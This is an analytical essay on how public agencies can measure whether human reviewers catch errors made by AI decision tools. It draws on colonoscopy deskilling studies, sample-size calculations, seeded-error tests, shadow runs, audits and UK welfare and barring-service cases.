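A person who leaves part of a job to software may get worse at doing that part unaided, and a reviewer needs that unaided skill to notice what the software has missed. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

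Beforehand, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average. On days when the software was on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than before, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

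The software may not have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also saw the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

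Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost skill, since three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they had to decide without help. That would be better news, because attention should recover more quickly than a lost ability.

A Norwegian trial fits this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

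| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after removal than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the software on other days, and that the effect may fade once the software is gone. This is only limited reassurance about human review, because reviewers keep using the system, which makes their situation closer to that of the Polish doctors.

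Other results suggest that doctors learn from using the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at one centre, in which detection without the software did not decline and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with such software later did better when working independently, but the study included only six people. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

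In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but object to the alarm about it. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as making sure they inspect the whole surface of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the abilities needed when the tool fails. They advise scheduling regular practice with the software off, and measuring performance with and without it separately. In reply, the Polish study's researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and asked for proper trials.

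None of these studies measured the catch rate, meaning how often doctors found growths that the software had missed. They also all concern one visual skill. A caseworker who stops calculating deductions by hand might forget the rules more slowly than a doctor loses the ability to spot growths, or faster if the rules change every year.

### What an agency could simulate before launch

An agency can fairly easily simulate harder errors once the software that makes them exists. It can raise the threshold, or run the next version on old cases, and then give reviewers the errors that remain. It can't do this for versions that don't exist yet, so results from before launch apply only to the software it tested.

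Rare errors can also be simulated, but a realistic test needs thousands of cases. Testing reviewers at several higher error rates and extrapolating would require fewer. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, reluctance grew roughly in proportion to the drop in target frequency, which gives this approach some support. But no comparison involved targets rarer than one in a hundred, so the method is least dependable for the most accurate systems.

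A test that lasts a full working day can show whether reviewers' attention flags by the afternoon. Researchers can also show reviewers several hundred correct outputs before the first wrong one, to see how they respond to a system with a good record. Neither test can reproduce a year in which the system has almost always been right and colleagues have stopped opening the files.

Staff lose skill only over months of real use, so a shadow run in which they decide every case without seeing the system's outputs would not reveal the loss. Before launch, an agency can measure how well its staff decide on their own. Without that figure, it cannot tell later whether they have got worse. Allegheny's call workers had learned their job before the screening tool arrived. People hired afterwards have no earlier performance to compare with, and it could take years to find out whether they learn to notice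 when the tool is wrong.

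## How a review step can be tested before, during and after rollout

An agency can test a review step by giving reviewers outputs whose correct answers are known and recording whether they accept or change each one. It can use old cases in a training room or live claims. As the test gets closer to ordinary work, its results become more believable, but mistakes start to cost real people money. With every method, a good system makes few errors, so even a large test may contain too few to measure the share that reviewers catch.

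### How many errors a test needs

If a system gets 1% of its cases wrong, a test with 1,000 cases will contain about ten errors. If reviewers catch eight of the ten, their catch rate in the test is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 44% to 97%.

The number of errors needed for a given margin m is about 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / m², where c is the expected catch rate. For a catch rate of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or 246 errors. The number of cases needed to collect them depends on the system.

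| System error rate | Cases needed to find 246 errors | Review time at ten minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,460 | 410 hours |
| 5% | 4,920 | 820 hours |
| 1% | 24,600 | 4,100 hours |
| 0.1% | 246,000 | 41,000 hours |

Without a reference answer for each of these cases, nobody knows which 246 are errors. For most agencies, producing those answers would cost far more than the reviewers' time.

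The wrongful override rate is much easier to measure, because correct outputs are plentiful. If reviewers wrongly change 20 of the 990 correct outputs in the smaller test, the interval is only about 1.2% to 3.1%. These reviewers corrected eight of the ten errors but introduced 20, so they made the decisions worse, and would have even if they had caught all ten. An agency that only wants to know whether review helps may therefore need far fewer cases than one that wants a precise catch rate.

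### Simulated casework with seeded errors

The safest test uses old cases with settled answers instead of live ones. The agency plants known mistakes in some of the system's outputs and asks staff to review the whole set as if the cases were live. The set must also include correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The test doesn't change the outcome for any claimant, though old files still contain private information.

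Seeding greatly reduces the number of cases that reviewers must check. If testers plant errors in 5% of the outputs, a test with 246 errors needs 4,920 cases instead of 24,600. If they plant errors in half the outputs, it needs only 492 cases, or about 82 hours of reviewing, but the test is less realistic because the prevalence effect disappears when every second output is wrong.

The choice of errors in a test matters as much as their number. If reviewers catch 95% of mistyped wages and 25% of overlooked second jobs, a test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 60%. But if nine in ten of the system's real errors are overlooked jobs, equally careful reviewers would catch only about 32% of errors in live use. Testers should therefore report a separate rate for each type of error, and combine the rates only once they know how common each type is.

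The food-benefit study by Chohlas-Wood is a different kind of simulation because no reviewers took part. It uses SNAP audit records to compare ways of choosing which files to check before payment. Under its main assumptions, combining AI flags with risk scores brings 26 of 27 jurisdictions with high error rates below the federal penalty threshold. Where risk scores alone would also achieve this, they typically cost about seven times as much. The study represents reviewers with two fixed rates, the 80% success rate for flagged errors mentioned earlier and a 50% chance that an ordinary search of one part of a file corrects the errors there.

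The ranking of the methods held up when Chohlas-Wood varied these success rates, so the study is reasonable evidence that flags would save staff time, but not that reviewers succeed 80% of the time. The model also leaves out reviewers who act on a false flag and spoil a correct payment. This matters little if 80 of every 100 flags are right, as the study assumes. At an 80% success rate, reviewers would correct 64 errors per 100 flags and add four if they wrongly acted on one in five of the false flags. If only 30 flags in 100 were right, they would correct 24 errors and add 14. Chohlas-Wood recommends first comparing the flags with human assessments of the same files, then running pilots that measure how accurately and quickly reviewers resolve flags in their normal work.

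### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the system processes real cases, but staff decide them without seeing its outputs. The agency investigates a random sample of these cases thoroughly enough to establish the right answers. This shows how often the system errs, what types of errors it makes, and what share of them leave some trace in the file.

A test in which nobody reviews the outputs gives no information about the reviewers. To test them as well, the agency needs a second group of staff who see the outputs and record what they would have decided, without affecting the actual cases. Adding this group roughly doubles the staff time for each case, which is probably why agencies skip it. The people whose cases are used face little risk beyond another use of their data, provided that the agency corrects any live decision it finds to be wrong.

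Treating caseworkers' existing decisions as the right answers saves money, but *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how misleading agreement can be. Yorke had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the British Parliament into 21 topics, using eight different set-ups. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same answer, which differed from the human coders' answer. When Yorke kept only the questions on which the set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no answer had changed. An agency that drops the cases its experts disagree about would make its system look more accurate in much the same way.

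Yorke's experiment also shows why a shadow run should use exactly the settings planned for launch. The eight set-ups were almost equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%. But if every output with a score below 0.99 had gone to a person, reviewers would have received 0.9% of outputs under one set-up and 41.0% under another. In an office with 10,000 cases a month, that would mean 90 reviews under the first and 4,100 under the second. Changing the prompt after the test could therefore leave reviewers with a workload the test didn't cover.

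The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the official who makes the decision. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the department checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. The tool went into general use in April 2026, and the department has not published the results of its later sampling. The 22% failure rate is useful, but it doesn't show how often officials would notice a faulty summary. The department could have tested this by giving officials the 45 failed summaries along with the interview transcripts. If officials had noticed about 80% of the faults, the department would have known their catch rate to within about 12 percentage points.

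### The summary tool at the Disclosure and Barring Service

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in the UK. Employers and others send it referrals about people who may be a danger. A caseworker first reads the file and decides whether the case should go further, a step called triage. The DBS now attaches an AI-written summary, with a citation for each point, to referrals that arrive online.

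*An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the official record of this tool, which the DBS published in October 2026. The DBS first tried the tool on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on roughly 140 real cases. According to the record, in the current phase the full triage team of about 16 people will use the tool for all their cases, around 1,200 a month. This is full deployment for triage, although the DBS calls the phase a "Public Beta", which suggests a limited live test.

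A test on 140 cases is small for this purpose. If one summary in 100 left out something that mattered, there would be about a 24% chance that the test included no such summaries. Even if the test found no errors, the true error rate could still be 2%, or about 25 referrals a month.

Illingworth found no published figure for how often the summaries are right, and the account of the record mentions no test of whether caseworkers notice errors in them. The record lists over-reliance as a risk, and the planned remedies are training, guidance, mandatory reading of the source documents, management oversight and quality checks. Apart from the quality checks and some of the management oversight, these are instructions to the caseworker. Illingworth quotes no standard for what the checks must find.

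Omissions are the main worry, because checking the citations will not reveal them. The DBS could use material it already has to test whether caseworkers notice omissions. It could remove one important fact from the summary of each of its 15 training cases, mix these cases with others whose summaries are complete, and give the full set to all 16 caseworkers. That would produce 240 chances to notice an omission, close to the 246 calculated earlier.

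Those 240 answers would provide less information than answers about 240 separate errors, however, because answers about the same omission tend to be alike. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where k is the number of answers per error and ρ measures how similar those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 16 answers per error and a ρ of 0.1, the 240 answers count as 96 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from five points to about eight.

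### Limited live tests with random assignment

A random draw should decide who gets the system in a limited live test, because the offices that volunteer will probably be the keenest and best staffed. An agency can randomly assign cases, caseworkers or whole offices. Assigning cases allows the smallest test, but caseworkers who handle cases both with and without the system may carry habits from one to the other. Assigning offices avoids this and includes the influence of local managers, whose attitude to overrides can matter a great deal. But with only ten offices, one unusual manager could sway the result.

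The natural test is to compare the existing process with the automated system and its reviewers by having auditors investigate a sample of final decisions from each. If the existing process gets 4% of decisions wrong, the agency would need about 1,900 audited decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%.

This comparison shows whether the public is better off, but not whether the reviewers contributed anything, since a good system could make up for useless review. To measure the reviewers' contribution, the software can store each output before the reviewer sees it, and auditors can compare both the stored output and the final decision with the right answer. The stored output shows what would have happened without review, so the agency doesn't need a third group in which outputs take effect unreviewed. The law may forbid such a group, and it would be hard to defend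 when benefits are refused. An agency can also randomise what reviewers see, as Kosuke Imai and colleagues did when they gave judges a risk score in only some cases.

A limited live test is the first stage where the system's wrong outputs can affect real people. Like a shadow run, it can miss rare errors, and it is usually too short to show how reviewers behave once they are used to the system.

DWP, the UK's welfare department, now has an opportunity to run such an experiment. Its Targeted Case Reviews check Universal Credit claims at risk of being incorrect and can find that someone gets too much or too little, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to select these claims, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select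 Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is now testing an AI model to select them and that staff will make all decisions.

The department has published little that would help anyone judge those staff. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share the department had upheld, and how the results differed between groups. The answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gives none of these figures. It states that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The department could still be using AI to choose claims for an accuracy review, so the answer leaves the MP's underlying question open.

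A proper test would select some claims with the model and others at random, keep staff from knowing which were which, and have a second team independently repeat a sample of the reviews. It should also measure the harm reviews do to claimants, because when the model selects a correct claim, the claimant has to go through a review even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. A policy officer at the anti-poverty charity Z2K told Big Issue that the review team suspends some people's payments and that a suspension can last for months. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026), a woman describes the effect of repeated reviews by a department that knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Nothing links her case to the AI model, but it shows how being selected unnecessarily can harm someone.

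### Why override rates mislead

If staff change 1% of a system's outputs once it is in full use, the system may be excellent or the staff may not be checking carefully. Two imaginary offices with 10,000 cases each show how either could be true.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| System errors | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors corrected | 80 | 100 |
| Right outputs wrongly changed | 20 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
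| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 900 |

A falling rate is just as ambiguous. It could mean that an update fixed the most obvious errors, or that staff have stopped opening the files.

The override rate is more informative when the agency already knows the system's error rate, for example from a shadow run. Reviewers cannot have corrected more errors than the number of outputs they changed, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the system's error rate. For Office B that limit is 1% / 10%, or 10%, which is enough to show that review has failed. For Office A the limit is 100%, which rules out no catch rate. A low override rate can therefore show that reviewers are missing most of a poor system's errors, but not that they are catching them.

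DWP's tool for matching claims to medical profiles could provide an example. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* reports that the tool has processed more than 780,000 Employment and Support Allowance cases since July 2020 with an 87% correct prediction rate, and that the department stresses that agents don't simply accept its suggestions. At that rate, agents would have received about 101,000 wrong suggestions, several hundred times as many as a precise test needs. If they changed 5% of all suggestions, they would have caught at most 38% of the wrong ones. These figures assume that somebody checked the suggestions independently to arrive at the 87%. If DWP instead counted the suggestions that agents left unchanged, the 87% means only that agents changed the other 13%.

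Outsiders can't even calculate the override rate for the model that scores requests for Universal Credit advances. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter to MPs in which DWP's top official said agents had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. But DWP withholds from its public record how much the model is used, so outsiders can't tell what share of the flagged requests agents rejected.

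### Blind second decisions

An agency can get a better measure by drawing a random sample of cases and asking a second official to decide each one without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. Where the two officials disagree, a senior colleague investigates. The extra decisions put claimants at little risk, and claimants whose cases were decided wrongly get a correction. If the agency makes the second decision before it sends out the first, it can prevent the harm altogether, though this causes some delay.

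The rate at which two officials disagree is not their error rate. If each gets 4% of yes-or-no decisions wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 7.7% of cases. If both always miss income that never reached the file, they will agree on all of those errors. Second decisions therefore work best for finding mistakes caused by haste or deference to the software, because the second official has not seen the software's output and can be given more time.

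DWP already has much of what this requires, because its staff don't know which advance requests a model referred. According to DWP, the comparison sample contains equal numbers of randomly drawn high-risk and low-risk requests. DWP still lacks a second answer for the same request.

In DWP's published results, the model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff declined the older group's referred requests 0.58 times as often. This suggests that staff caught many of the model's false alarms about older people. The model also referred people who are not UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and staff declined the two groups' referred requests at nearly the same rate. DWP counts a declined request as a correct referral, so by its measure the referrals of foreign nationals were about as accurate as the others. However, the figures would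 look the same if staff and the model were both biased against foreign nationals. Having a second employee review a few hundred of the referred requests, and fully investigating any disagreements, would help show whether staff were reviewing carefully or rushing. Detecting a bias that both employees had would also require investigating the cases on which they agreed.

### Seeded errors in live work

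Airports plant fictional weapons in X-ray images, which barely affects passengers. An agency could similarly add fictional claims to its caseworkers' queues, some with known mistakes in their outputs and others with correct outputs.

The main advantage of planting errors is that it takes little extra work. Staff would be reviewing cases anyway, and a planted error needs no investigation. An office with 10,000 cases a month that plants 50 errors a month will have the 246 it needs within five months. If the system's own error rate is 1%, the planted errors raise the share of wrong outputs to only about 1.5%, so errors stay rare.

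Seeding can also give a rough idea of how many real errors get past reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and correct 400 real ones during the same months. If real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones, there were about 500 real errors (400 / 0.8), and about 100 got through. That assumption is weak because testers can only plant mistakes they have thought of, and an error nobody has thought of is probably harder to spot, so 100 is likely to be too low.

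Benefit claims are harder to fake than luggage, because a caseworker who phones the fictional applicant will discover that the claim is fake, and careful caseworkers are the most likely to phone. Planting a wrong output in a real claim would solve this, but the error could then become the actual decision on someone's claim. An agency that does this needs software that blocks the decision until it has restored the right output, and preferably a person who checks that it has.

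Regular seeding also changes what it measures, because reviewers look harder when they expect planted errors. That is a benefit if the agency keeps planting errors. If it seeds for three months, publishes the catch rate and stops, reviewers may become less attentive and catch fewer errors than the published rate suggests.

### Appeals and audits

Appeals cost an agency nothing extra to collect and can turn up facts that were never in the file. In *AA v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2025), an Upper Tribunal judge found that the DBS had based a decision to bar someone on mistakes of fact and had also made material mistakes of law, and sent the case back for a fresh decision. The case number dates from 2023, and the ruling came in July 2025, before the DBS published the record of its summary tool. An agency that relies on appeals to reveal a fault in its review may wait years.

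Appeals also come only from people with a reason to complain. Someone the DBS has barred may appeal. But if a summary omits the key evidence and a caseworker closes the case at triage, the person concerned has no reason to object, and the children at risk do not know there was a decision. Appeals therefore reveal almost none of the errors that worry Illingworth most. Claimants who are refused an advance by DWP can appeal in the usual way, but there is no distinct process for cases the model referred. Unless the department links its appeal records to its records of those referrals, appeals will not show whether the model's cases go wrong more often.

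Random audits avoid both problems because the agency chooses the cases. SNAP's monthly audits are about as good as such checks get, and they record the cause of each error, such as a mistyped figure or unreported income. But auditors draw the sample that Chohlas-Wood used from households that receive benefits, so it excludes families the state wrongly turned away.

To measure review, auditors need the system's original output, the reviewer's decision and the right answer for each case. Many agencies will have to change their software to keep the original output. Even with these records, an audit will catch few errors if errors are rare. In Office A, reviewers accepted 9,900 outputs, of which 20 were wrong, so an audit of 1,000 accepted outputs would find about two of the errors. Auditing all 100 overrides is easy and gives a good figure for how many were wrong, but it doesn't find the errors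 that reviewers accepted. An agency with an accurate system therefore needs seeded errors as well as audits.

### Monitoring duties after launch

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Under Article 26, an agency using such a system must also monitor it, and must suspend its use if there is reason to think that it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither article mentions measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch, so an agency could monitor its software's accuracy for years without checking its reviewers.

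Yorke examined 37 British and European policy documents and found that both groups expect testing and oversight. The British documents tend to have public bodies check their own use of AI. The European ones put substantial testing duties on providers, but let them choose important measures and the thresholds for passing. This freedom is reasonable because a suitable test for a food benefit would make no sense for a barring decision, but it also lets the organisation being examined set its own threshold, possibly after it has seen the results. Expectations about reporting do not consistently cover how outputs reach a human reviewer.

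Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that pilots and audits of anti-fraud tools should examine how people use the tools as well as whether the model is accurate. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found in October 2026 that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already pilots and refines new ideas before scaling them up, though it needs to apply good practice more consistently (*DWP's approach to innovation*).

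### Staged approval and stopping rules

The methods can form a single approval process in which the agency must produce evidence at each stage before exposing more people to the system. The conditions below are one way to do this.

| Stage | Evidence needed to continue | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated casework | Reviewers catch the main types of error and spoil few right outputs | They miss a serious type even with plenty of time |
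| Shadow run | The agency knows the error rate for each type, at the settings planned for launch | Many serious errors leave no trace in the file |
| Limited live test | Audited decisions are at least as accurate as under the existing process | Audited errors reach a set number, or somebody suffers severe harm |
| Full deployment | Seeded errors and audits keep meeting the minimum standard | The catch rate drops below the minimum, or the software changes without a new test |

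A staged rollout can restrain an agency only if the agency writes down the thresholds for each stage before it starts. It must also measure the existing process, because "at least as accurate" has no meaning without a baseline. Somebody outside the project should have the power to stop it, since the team that built a system can always explain away a bad month. The agency should also commit in advance to reopening decisions made during any stage that fails.

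A stopping rule can be simple. Suppose the existing process gets 4% of decisions wrong, and the agency will halt the live test if auditors find 14 or more errors in 200 decisions. If the new process is as good as the old one, the rule will still halt the test by chance about 3% of the time. If the new process gets 10% wrong, the rule will halt the test about 94% of the time. But at 6%, it will do so only about 32% of the time, so a moderately worse process will often get through one check.

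Repeating the check on fresh batches of 200 makes the agency more likely to notice a problem, but it also produces more false alarms. Over ten batches, a process as good as the old one would have about a 27% chance of triggering the rule at least once. The agency can set a higher limit for each batch, or respond to a first alarm with a larger audit instead of a permanent halt. A count also doesn't measure severity, which Gaube and colleagues include in their definition of effective oversight. One family left without food for a month may be reason enough to stop, even if the count is below the limit.

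### Harm while the evidence accumulates

Any live test is open to the objection that it exposes real people to the errors reviewers miss. These people have usually not agreed to take part, and benefit claimants can't avoid the test by going to another office. Many are poor or ill, and an error that is acknowledged two months later can leave them unable to pay rent in the meantime.

The scale of this harm depends on the test. If the new process gets 6% of decisions wrong instead of 4%, a live test on 1,900 cases will cause about 38 extra wrong decisions. Launching the same process for everyone in a department with 10,000 cases a month would cause 200 extra every month, probably with nobody measuring them. A limited test therefore harms fewer people than an unmeasured launch, but it still harms about 38 people, for the benefit of others, who would have been better off under the old process.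 If the new process is better than the old one, the comparison group loses out instead.

An agency can reduce the harm further by letting approvals take effect at once and having a second official check every refusal before the letter goes out. Reviewers would still work under normal pressure, and the test would still record their mistakes, but few families would receive a wrong refusal. Reviewers may be less careful if they know that a colleague is checking, so the test could show somewhat more errors than they would ordinarily make. That bias is tolerable when the alternative is to discover errors only after claimants have wrongly been refused support.

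When an official wrongly closes a report about a child at risk, the error may come to light only after the child is hurt, unless the second check is as good as an investigation. For such decisions, the agency should rely mainly on evidence from simulated casework and shadow runs, and should demand a much higher standard at those stages before it allows a live test.
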